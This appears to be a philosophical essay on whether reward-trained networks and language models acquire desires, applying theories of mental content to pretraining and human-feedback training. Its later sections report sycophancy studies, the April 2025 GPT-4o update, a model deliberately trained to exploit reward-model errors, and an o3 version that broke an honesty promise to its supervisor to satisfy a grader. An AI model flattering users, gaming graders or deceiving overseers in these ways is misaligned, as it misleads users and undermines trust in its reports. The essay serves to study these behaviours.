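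Papineau's rule requires a system with separate beliefs and desires. He doubts there is any fact about exactly what the frog's signal means, because he supposes that the same sight always makes the frog do the same thing. (He has heard that real frogs stop snapping once they have eaten enough flies, which would make them less simple.) Elsewhere he calls it "a moot point" whether people should speak of representation in such cases. Ward (2026) similarly counts a directive state, one that guides what a system does, as a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. If the summariser is only a collection of narrow habits, it meets neither condition and has no definite desire.

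Dretske came to this problem through marine bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets guide them down towards magnetic north and into the low-oxygen sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets are then misrepresenting the water above if their function is to indicate a lack of oxygen, but working perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske once proposed that a creature can represent the more distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because otherwise its state could instead represent a fixed list of nearer signs. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which fixes the list. For a network deployed with frozen weights, training stops adding to the list at deployment.

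Suppose a pattern of activity in the record occurred with all 500 approved summaries and no others. On the strict reading of Dretske, the pattern indicates approval, because approval was certain whenever the pattern occurred. It doesn't indicate the intended outcome, whose probability given the pattern was only 0.94 (470/500). But the pattern may equally indicate some sign of approval that all 500 summaries shared, such as a confident tone. In a large model, the correlation might also be a coincidence. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and a given property. Even if the pattern does represent approval, on Dretske's account it is something like a belief, not a desire.

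| Rule | What the network wants | Effect of the 60 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | Whatever the circuit does most directly, such as naming the main finding | None |
| Millikan | Approval or a high score | They exclude the intended outcome |
| Papineau | The intended outcome, approval or a high score, depending on how its behaviour changes with its beliefs | They don't decide between these |
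| Dretske | Nothing, because the training software made the score reinforcing | They affect only what the network's indicators represent |

### Whether indeterminacy defeats the argument

According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a theory has an indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense support only one. It isn't clear that the frog is such a case. Fodor, Millikan and Neander each prefer a different content, and Papineau thinks they disagree because there is nothing to discover. Daniel Dennett also thinks indeterminacy in simple cases is harmless. Price, by contrast, holds that each trait has one correct function, and proposes principles for finding it. Berent Enç agrees that these theories need determinate functions, but doubts that her principles supply them.

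We have even fewer common-sense intuitions about the summariser than about the frog. So if premise 1 doesn't settle whether the summariser wants approval, a high score or an informative summary, that isn't much of an objection to it.

If nothing settles whether the network wants approval or the intended outcome, nobody is entitled to conclude that it does *not* want what its designers intended. Nicholas Agar suggests that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving food", which combines the properties that mattered to selection. Similarly, one could say that the summariser wants an informative summary that raters approve of, in which case the designers' aim is part of what it wants. If Papineau's rule is correct, the network might have a definite desire for the intended outcome, which would make the conclusion false.

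Learning-history accounts still support the weaker conclusion that a network's basic desires are for effects that helped to earn reward. This rules out some desires. Suppose the designers also hoped that the summaries would be fair to the engineers who wrote the reports, but fairness never influenced a rater or a score. Then, on a learning-history account, the network has no basic desire for fairness, however well it understands what the designers hoped.

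A defender of the original argument could reply that the 60 disagreements matter despite being few. If a high score counts as 1 and a low score as 0, then at the rates in the record a network that always achieved the intended outcome would average 0.94, and one that always won approval would average 1. If the network can recognise the cases in which the two differ, further training will tend to strengthen whatever makes it choose approval in those cases. It would then become more likely to leave out the cable for a rater who dislikes bad news, which on Papineau's rule is evidence that it wants approval. The flattery that researchers have measured in language models may have arisen this way.

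This reply is plausible, but it makes the conclusion depend on how often the candidates differ in training and whether the network can detect when they do. If they never differ, the scores are the same for both. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training, so an agent got the same reward whether it was aiming for the coin or for the end.

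## Whether next-token pretraining gives desires or only representations

In CoinRun, each of the agent's moves affected what it saw next and whether it got the reward. A language model's predictions during pretraining don't change the text it receives, which somebody has already written. But pretraining is also when a large model learns most of what it represents about people, including what they want. Could learning to predict text also make the model want something?

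### What prediction training rewards

The loss at each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in the training text, "The main cable is" continues with "sound" 70 per cent of the time and "corroded" 30 per cent, and nothing earlier in a report shows which is coming. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of about 1.39, because its loss is very high whenever the next word is "corroded". Training therefore favours probabilities that match how often writers used each word in that context.

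Next-token pretraining doesn't favour making the text easier to predict. Suppose the next word in an engineer's report could be "sound" or "corroded". The ten tokens after "sound" are usually stock phrases, with a total loss of 10, while the ten after "corroded" are unusual technical details, with a total loss of 30. If the model's own words became part of its next input, and it wrote "sound" 70 per cent of the time and "corroded" otherwise, its average loss on the next ten tokens would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16. It could cut this to 10 by always writing "sound". In pretraining, always predicting "sound" wouldn't make the later tokens easier to predict, because the next input contains the word the engineer wrote, whatever the model predicted.

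Later tokens do affect training in another way. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which the computation at each token can use the activations at earlier tokens. The loss on a later token therefore sends a gradient back through those earlier activations. So training can favour an activation at one word because it helps predict a later word, even though the model's outputs have no effect on the training text.

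### Butlin's instrumental view

According to the "instrumental view" that Butlin defends, a system is an agent, and so has goals, if and only if:

1. learning is part of the reason why it responds to some inputs with one output and to others with another; and
2. this learning is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it uses information about how outputs lead to later inputs, and that it works to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes.

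Butlin added the requirement about instrumental value because of systems like AlexNet, a network that learned from labelled images to sort them into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training gave the pattern control over the output "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for a recruited indicator, which makes it an agent on his theory. Butlin finds this implausible. AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but its answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't be giving that answer for the sake of anything later.

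DQN, the Atari player, is different because nobody tells it which joystick move was correct. It gets only the next screen and the change in the score, so learning to play well means learning to exploit the effects of its own moves. It can do this without representing where each move leads. In Monte Carlo control, a system plays many complete episodes, averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and shifts towards the actions with higher averages. Butlin counts this as enough for agency because an action's consequences affect the total reward.

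Butlin concludes that language models with only pretraining are not agents. Their outputs never affected their later inputs during training, so they can't have learned to exploit such effects. When people use these models, they feed each new word back in as input. Choosing words for the sake of later ones would then be useful, but the models had no opportunity to learn this in training.

### An exact mimic of an agent

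Suppose engineers record what DQN does on millions of screens, then use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it perfectly. Butlin denies that this mimic is an agent. DQN moves left because moving left led to points. The mimic does so because DQN did, and the points explain its behaviour only by explaining where its training data came from. This matters for pretraining because a pretrained model is also a mimic. It has learned to continue text as human writers do, and those writers chose their words for many different purposes.

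Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to theories on which two identical models can differ because of their training. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a pretrained model's weights unchanged because the model was already as good as it could be. If fine-tuning is what makes a model's words refer to things, then this model's words refer, while those of an identical model that skipped fine-tuning don't. Søgaard is discussing reference, but one could raise the same objection to Butlin's account of goals. Butlin would probably not be persuaded, since he also accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. And identical things can sometimes differ because of their histories, since one of two identical banknotes may be a forgery. But people usually attribute goals to predict and explain behaviour, and knowing which model is DQN and which is its mimic doesn't help predict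 what either will do.

A comparison with people gives Butlin some support, because copying behaviour can pass on its function without passing on a desire. A child might copy her mother's habit of turning a certain tap before leaving the house, without knowing that it shuts off the gas. The habit spread from mother to child because it prevents leaks, so on Millikan's theory it may have the function of preventing them, even though the child doesn't yet want to prevent leaks.

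If the tap jams, though, the mother will look for another way to shut off the gas. An *exact* mimic would have to do the same, and respond sensibly to every other obstacle. That makes it much harder to deny that the mimic wants to prevent a leak. So Butlin's verdict is more convincing when the agent being mimicked also acts mostly from habit, as DQN arguably does, than when it adapts its means to its ends, as human writers do.

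Butlin considers defining actions by the reasoning that immediately precedes them, which would allow some mimics to be agents. He rejects this partly because neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning, so the definition couldn't distinguish them. That is a good reason to deny that such reasoning is necessary for agency, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is insufficient. He also allows that a chatbot built on a pretrained model could act instrumentally if it predicted how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluated the conversations that might result, and chose its reply accordingly. If a mimic had learned to do this inside its weights, it would be odd to deny it goals because of the kind of data it learned from.

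### Verdicts for each kind of training

Butlin mentions a model that OpenAI fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on human judgements, but doesn't say whether it is an agent. The table applies his criterion to the usual kinds of training and marks which verdicts are his.

| Training | Do the model's outputs change its later inputs? | Does it produce goals? | Whose verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No | No | Butlin's |
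| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | Inferred from his verdict on supervised learning |
| Offline preference training | No | Unclear | Inferred |
| Reinforcement learning on single replies | Not from one reply to the next, but each token changes the input for the next token | No if each reply is one output, yes if each token is | Inferred, partly from his verdict on slot-machine problems |
| Multi-step reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | His for systems like DQN, inferred for language models |

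In offline preference training, engineers collect pairs of replies in advance and mark one of each pair as better. Training then raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The model produces nothing during training, so there are no episodes of interaction in the ordinary sense, which suggests it doesn't acquire goals. But each comparison judges a whole reply, so an early sentence can gain probability because of what it led to, much as an action does in Monte Carlo control. Butlin's wording doesn't settle whether learning from a record of someone else's episodes is enough to give a model goals.

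Reinforcement learning on single replies meets his criterion if each token counts as an output, as with the summariser. Multi-step training is the clearest case. An assistant might search a database, read the results and edit a file, but get a score only when the task is finished, so most of its steps are worth taking only because of what they make possible.

### What pretrained states represent

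A model could have representations without having goals, and its representations limit what it could come to want. For example, a model can't want a bridge repaired if nothing inside it represents bridges.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a language model's states can be about things outside text. They draw two requirements from theories of content like Millikan's and Shea's: a state must carry information about something in the world, and learning or selection must have favoured it for doing so. They think text can supply the information, because people write about what they see and do. This connection is indirect, as is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they know about only from others.

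The requirement about selection is harder to meet. The theory requires functions that concern particular things in the world, and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises the worry that training could not give a model any. In response, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from further functions it serves by doing so. Their most direct argument concerns training after pretraining. If judges always prefer the more factually accurate of two answers, and engineers train the model on those preferences, the training favours internal states that track the facts.

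Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar claim about pretraining, though in a later post on the paper they say they make it "more tentatively". Any situation can be described in many ways, so a model that infers the situation behind a text needs much less capacity than one that memorises wordings. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose activations track the board and affect the moves it predicts. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, because ordinary text lacks a board game's fixed set of pieces and strict rules.

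*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses the same kind of theory to reach a different conclusion. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards human beliefs expressed in texts and ratings.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is then wrong if a model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the next word. Williams thinks that pretraining sets only the prediction task, because an update depends on which word came next and not on whether the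 resulting sentence was true. Ratings can make truth matter, but raters who haven't heard the news will go on rewarding "Warsaw", so the training will track what they believe.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes the related complaint that a model gets its connection to the world from human raters. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, but a model faces no such test of its own. This shows that the model depends on people, but its states could still be about the world, just as someone who has only read about uranium can think about it by relying on other people's contact with it.

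The conclusion about co-occurrence also doesn't follow from the loss alone. A bookmaker who cares only about how people will bet may still keep accurate records of the horses' form, because it affects the betting. Similarly, Williams points out that a model whose only task is to predict words might do so partly by representing how the world is. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a resemblance between the model and the world isn't enough to answer it. For example, when researchers gave language models the names of colours, the similarities among the resulting activations partly matched those among the colours themselves. But the way people use colour words has much the same structure, so the models might have been tracking only that usage.

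Williams therefore asks whether a model *exploits* a resemblance, meaning that the relevant structure affects the model's later computation and that the model does better at its task because the structure matches the world. Some evidence supports the first condition. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that a model answering questions about capitals adds a vector, or list of numbers, to its activations. When they added the same vector in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

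To find out which match matters, Williams proposes bringing a model's activations closer either to the real relations between countries and capitals or to the statistics of which names occur together. These differ because "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". The model probably relies on whichever match improves its performance more when strengthened. Chen and colleagues (2023) came fairly close to this experiment when they pushed the activations for a city away from its actual coordinates and found that the models became worse at naming its country. But these models had only been pretrained, so on Williams's view the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were in text rather than whether they were true. They also didn't test the rival explanation that the models relied on word statistics.

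There is a fairly good case that pretrained states represent more than word statistics for board games, but the question is still open for ordinary text. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states might not correspond to human concepts at all, since its training differs so much from anything in human history. A desire built from such states could be hard to describe.

### Representing a desire and having one

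Suppose a pretrained model does represent the world, including the people in it. Many of its training texts are about people who want things. If a building contractor in a story wants to hide a crack in a wall, a model that represents this desire will better predict that he orders plaster and changes the subject when the inspector calls. Pretraining would therefore favour a state that represents the contractor's desire.

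That doesn't make it the model's desire. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 such stories, and the contractor succeeds in 300 of them. If the stories give no earlier hint of how they end, the model minimizes its average loss by giving success a probability of 0.3. A state that always pushed the prediction towards success would raise the loss, so training would weaken it. More basically, Papineau's schema requires that earlier states of this type sometimes brought about the thing desired, and no state in the model had ever caused a crack to stay hidden, because the author had already decided how each story ended. The state helped the model predict an author's words, so its function is to match what the contractor wants, which makes it a belief about him or something like one.

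A thought experiment from Coelho Mollo and Millière makes the same point without involving language. They imagine implants that record everything a person senses and every movement she makes, and a network that learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. Suppose it receives a recording of Nora walking into her kitchen. To predict that her hand will move towards the kettle, the network may need to represent that she wants tea. But we would have no reason to think that the network wants tea, or wants Nora to have any.

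The distinction becomes harder to apply once a model generates text. If engineers connect a pretrained model to an email account and prompt it to continue as the contractor, the state that helped it predict his words will now help it produce them, and the inspector may receive a misleading email. If only a state's current effects matter, this one is beginning to play the role of a desire. On the historical theory, it is still a belief about a character, though it now has new effects. The email can mislead the inspector even if the state is not a desire. Later training could also give the model a different history by selecting a character and rewarding the results of acting like it.

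### The best case for desires in a pretrained model

Predicting the next token correctly is better described as a pretrained model's function than as a basic desire, although it would be the obvious candidate for one because training rewarded it. On Papineau's account, a desire leads to different behaviour when beliefs about how to satisfy it change. In pretraining, the model only outputs probabilities and cannot arrange to get easier text, so nothing in this training would favour a separate state for finding ways to predict better.

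Evidence that models plan ahead seems more promising. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for possible rhymes that activate before it writes the line. But the model had further training after pretraining, so this finding doesn't show that pretraining alone leads to planning.

Pretraining can favour guessing a rhyme before the line reaches it. A poet who has ended one line with "night" may choose the words of the next line to lead up to "light". A model that has already guessed "light" can predict those words better, and losses on later words adjust earlier activations. If the model's rhyme feature arose this way, it was originally a forecast of the word a poet was leading up to. It would have the function of bringing about a rhyme only if later training had rewarded the model for lines it wrote itself. Butlin anticipated something like this in 2022, allowing that pretrained models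 might learn to choose a word partly by looking at which words could follow it, but denying that this would be agency if it served only to make the next word more likely.

Learning from examples in a prompt provides a better case for desires. Suppose a user gives a pretrained model four inspection reports, each followed by a summary that opens with the worst defect, and then a fifth report. The model will probably open its summary with the worst defect too. Von Oswald and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained to predict sequences can develop a form of gradient descent that runs in their activations while the weights stay fixed. Citing this work, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may infer the task from the examples, build an internal objective to match, and adjust its activations to meet it. A state that specifies a result, together with a process that moves the output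 towards it, is at least similar to a desire.

On the historical theory, the content of an objective inside the model would depend on what pretraining favoured the mechanism for, which was continuing a text as its author would. A model that continues four summaries that mention the worst defect would just as readily continue four that leave it out. This doesn't rule out a desire, since people also form desires to suit what others ask of them. But if the objective's function is to capture what the author is doing, it is another representation of someone else's aim. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are more sympathetic than most to the idea that language models have minds, also focus on representations and say much less about dispositions to act.

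To look for a difference between having desires and having only representations, researchers could alter a model's output as it writes. Suppose a model writing a summary is about to call the main cable "corroded", and researchers replace the word with "sound". A system that only predicts text should treat the change as evidence about the author and go on to describe the cable as fine. A system that wanted the reader to learn about the cable should try to correct the error. The test would not be decisive, because people sometimes correct themselves in writing, and a good enough predictor would imitate that. Researchers could learn more by varying the error and the prompt to see whether the corrections kept leading to the same result, even where a human author would probably have let the mistake stand.

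## What training on human ratings makes a model want

Unlike pretraining, human-feedback training lets a model learn from the consequences of its own words. If any ordinary stage of training makes a language model want people's approval, it is probably this one. In the example of the 1,000 summaries, the score always followed the rater's judgement, but in practice it usually comes from a reward model, and a rater may never see the answer.

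### From comparisons to a score

Suppose Nora sends an assistant the bridge report and says she thinks the main cable is sound. One possible answer agrees with her, and another points out the corrosion. When raters compare the two, they choose the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time. Engineers fit a reward model to many such choices, normally with the Bradley–Terry formula, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

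P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, and r is the reward model's score. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model to raise the formula's probability for the choices raters made. To match a 60 per cent preference for the agreeable answer, its score has to be higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores would not change the probabilities.

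At this step the engineers train the reward model, not the assistant. The updates favour whatever in the reward model helps it predict the raters' choices. The raters have already made those choices, so the reward model is much like a pretrained model predicting the end of a story. On the historical theory, the reward model has something like beliefs about what raters prefer, but no desire for anyone to approve of anything.

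Those beliefs can be false. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people's preferences with those of reward models, which are trained to imitate them, using pairs of answers that isolate features such as wordiness. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models favoured features that people slightly disliked. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

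### Optimisation with a penalty

Engineers then train the assistant to get high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base)

("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy, π, would give. The second measures how far π has moved from the starting model, π_base. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) over π's own answers, and it is zero when the two models are the same. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. If training could find the best possible policy, the result would be:

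π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose there are only two answers to Nora, and the starting model agrees with her 30 per cent of the time. The agreeable answer scores 0.41 higher, and e^0.41 is about 1.5. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the assistant agrees 39 per cent of the time. With β = 5, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times over, and the assistant agrees 76 per cent of the time, so a mild preference among raters has become a strong tendency in the model. But if the starting model had agreed only once in 1,000 times, training with β = 5 would have raised this to less than 1 per cent. As Shapira and colleagues point out, optimisation has little effect where the starting model was already sure of its answer.

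The selected effect at this step is a high score. Earlier states in the assistant sometimes brought about a high score, as Papineau's schema requires. If the reward model is fixed, those states never brought about a person's approval, because nobody reads the assistant's answers.

A defender of the approval account could say that the assistant wants to give answers *of a kind that raters approve of*. An answer can be of that kind even if nobody reads it, just as a berry can be nourishing even if nobody eats it. Developers may also collect new ratings of the assistant's recent answers and retrain the reward model on them, in which case real approval helps shape the weights. Both replies are reasonable, but wherever the reward model is wrong about what people approve of, training favours answers that score well over answers that people would approve of.

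The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a problem for the claim that a network desires whatever its training rewarded. Staying close to that model also raises the total reward, so the claim seems to imply that the assistant wants to resemble its former self. More plausibly, the penalty explains why some older states survive. A habit of hedging, for instance, may remain because removing it would increase the penalty more than it would raise the score. The habit's function would then come from whatever effect led earlier training to favour it.

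### When no person does the rating

Developers also use language models as raters, giving them written principles such as "choose the more honest answer". The developers' intentions then influence training more directly, because the rater reads a statement of them each time it chooses between answers. But the assistant gets the reward whenever the rater finds that an answer satisfies the principle, even if the rater is mistaken. As with human raters, this leaves open whether the assistant wants the rater's approval or the thing the principle describes.

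Written instructions can still change what earns reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2. The researchers added a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers. Answers that scored well with this exchange were less sycophantic than answers that scored well without it, but both versions did much worse than an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. In one test, the researchers told a model to agree with common misconceptions, sampled 4,096 replies to each and kept the one with the highest score. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the replies they kept were sycophantic when the reward model scored them without the added exchange, compared with about 25 per cent when the ideal judge did.

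In programming and mathematics, automatic tests can replace raters. A program gets a reward if it passes a set of tests, and a proof gets one if a checker accepts it. Human approval is then no longer a candidate for what the model wants. In programming, the remaining candidates are writing a correct program and writing one that passes the tests. These can also differ, as when a model exploits a bug in the scoring code. Shapira and colleagues would regard a bias in such a reward as a mistake in specifying the test, whereas a bias in a reward learned from people reflects what those people prefer.

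### The case for approval

Raters may reward a gentle reply to a grieving user, a short proof and a vivid poem. The designers intended something different in each case, but the high-scoring answers were all ones that people liked, or that the reward model predicted they would like. If the assistant had a mechanism for working out what raters like and aiming at it, that mechanism would help with every task, so updates from every task would strengthen it, whereas only some would strengthen a mechanism for being accurate. Whenever approval and the intended outcome conflict, as they did in 60 of the 1,000 summaries, training favours approval.

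This is a good argument that aiming at approval would be useful, but it doesn't show that training produces such an aim. A large collection of narrow habits, such as praising poems and apologising after complaints, might earn nearly the same score. Gradient descent could also find those habits more easily, because each one raises the score on its own.

It also matters whose approval the assistant is thought to want. A sycophantic assistant flatters the user, but its reward came from raters, who may be different people. If it wants the raters' approval, flattering the user is only a means of getting it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to favour answers that share it. But Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes chose answers that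 endorsed a misconception even when somebody else had stated it. These raters had no internet access, so they could not look up the facts and judged partly by how convincing the answers were.

### Evidence of sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had released by 2023. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. Accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent when users suggested a wrong answer, even if they said they were unsure. When the researchers responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants could identify John Donne as the author of a poem but often discussed it as Sylvia Plath's if a user attributed it to her, so ignorance doesn't easily explain the error.

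To test whether ratings might be responsible, the researchers had a language model describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, then checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, so the ratings favoured part of what the designers intended.

As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes and followed fewer wrong suggestions. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so reward can't fully explain its sycophancy.

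In a newer study, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user expressed a false belief and had reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample increased agreement on these questions and reduced it on the others.

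This result supports a link between reward and sycophancy, but it also weakens the case for inferring what a model wants from its sycophancy. Choosing among a model's answers doesn't change its weights, so it can't give the model a new aim. Yet someone who saw only the chosen answers might think the model had become more eager to please.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how eight models respond to requests for personal advice. The models reassured users about their feelings in 76 per cent of replies on average, compared with 22 per cent for human advisers. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One poster had left rubbish hanging from a branch in a park without bins, and GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT at the time, praised the poster's intention to clean up. When the forum judged a poster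 to be at fault, the models disagreed in 42 per cent of cases on average.

The figure for reassurance needs some caution because, as *FIGS* (2026) objects, the automatic scorers in this line of work count warmth as sycophancy. In its tests, deliberately cold replies passed those scorers, but most of these replies failed a separate check for appropriate sympathy. The designers may have wanted the model to reassure people who are upset. The 42 per cent is better evidence of a problem, because it is harder to defend telling someone that he was right to leave rubbish in a tree.

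### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it a few days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

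The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of the pre-release evaluations had specifically measured sycophancy.

In this case the users were also the raters, so pleasing the user meant pleasing the rater. The episode fits the view that models come to want approval, but it can be explained equally well without that view. If the new ratings gave agreeable answers higher scores, training would have made such answers more common whether or not the model had any aim. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company didn't report retraining the model without the user ratings to see what difference they had made.

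OpenAI's shorter statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". "Disingenuous" suggests that the model knew better and was trying to please, but nothing in OpenAI's account of the training establishes that. The company also says it tries to reward answers for being correct, safe and liked by users. The designers therefore wanted approval to count, and their mistake was to give it too much weight.

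### A model trained to exploit a reward model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model that aimed at high scores. They first taught it about errors in reward models, which are kinds of answer that reward models supposedly rate too highly. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. Afterwards, it also exploited errors it had learned about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

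That result is hard to explain as a set of separate habits. If training had only given the model a habit for each error it practised on, it should have ignored other errors. Instead, it seems to have combined its beliefs about what reward models favour with something that turned them into behaviour. On Papineau's account, desires combine with beliefs in this way. If training favoured a mechanism for doing whatever scores well, the model's use of an error it hadn't practised on could have a derived function, like the octopus's new pattern.

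But the researchers created the conditions for such an aim by giving the model the relevant beliefs, then rewarding it for acting on them in cases chosen for that purpose. In ordinary training, most high-scoring answers are also reasonably good, and nobody deliberately chooses cases so that the reward model's mistakes are what the rewarded answers have in common. The experiment therefore shows that a network can have an aim of this kind and what it might look like, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Ordinary models may still be a little more like this one than these differences suggest, because their training data probably include published research on what reward models get wrong.

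### Sycophancy as a habit

A model might be sycophantic without having any state aimed at approval. Training may simply have made praise, apology and agreement more likely in certain contexts, just as it may have made bullet points more likely. The word "sycophancy" makes this possibility easy to overlook. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that it has traditionally meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presupposes a motive. Counting how often a model changes its answer doesn't establish that it has such a motive.

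*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides some good evidence for this reading. It used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Adding "I think the answer is B" to a question made B more probable, even in models that had only been through pretraining. So did adding "One of the listed options is B", which expresses no opinion. This mention had between half and all of the effect of a statement by a professor. So part of what looks like deference seems to come from the letter appearing in the prompt. Much of the rest may come from prediction, since in ordinary texts an expert's claim is a good clue to the answer that follows.

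When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training gave way more often. This change had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave way most often, and training on preferences then reduced the tendency. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't reward a model for winning anyone's approval, so on the historical theory, the habit probably didn't originally serve to win approval. The people who wrote or chose the demonstrations may have liked apologetic answers, but the model could have copied the habit without the desire behind it.

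The OLMo 2 models showed the opposite pattern, giving way more often at each later stage. Later training may have kept the habit because it earned higher scores, which would give the habit a new function. Even so, the habit may be only a fixed response to one kind of message, not a desire for high scores. Yao and colleagues tested fairly small models and looked only at the letter each model chose, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

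There may also be no single state behind all this behaviour. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. The outputs were so similar that a classifier given the text alone identified the kind correctly only 57.8 per cent of the time. But inside the model, the three kinds had perfectly separable representations from the fourteenth layer onwards and relied on different circuits. This is some evidence against a general aim of winning approval, but it doesn't rule one out, because a person who wants to be liked may also flatter, apologise and agree through different mental processes.

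### A test that separates the two readings

As with the summariser, changing what the model believes about its raters can separate the two readings. An assistant that agrees with Nora to get high ratings should stop once it believes raters mark down agreement, while one that agrees out of habit should keep agreeing.

This test is unreliable when the new information is in the prompt, because the model may disbelieve it or guess that it is being tested. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, an automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. None of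 the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no new behaviour to imitate.

The conflict between the grader and the leaders matters because, in early trials with documents about only one authority, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that began writing code in the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please users rather than the grader. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. In short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

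They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A simple habit of keeping or breaking promises can't explain why the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version apparently used its beliefs about the grader to decide what to do, although nobody had deliberately trained it to do so.

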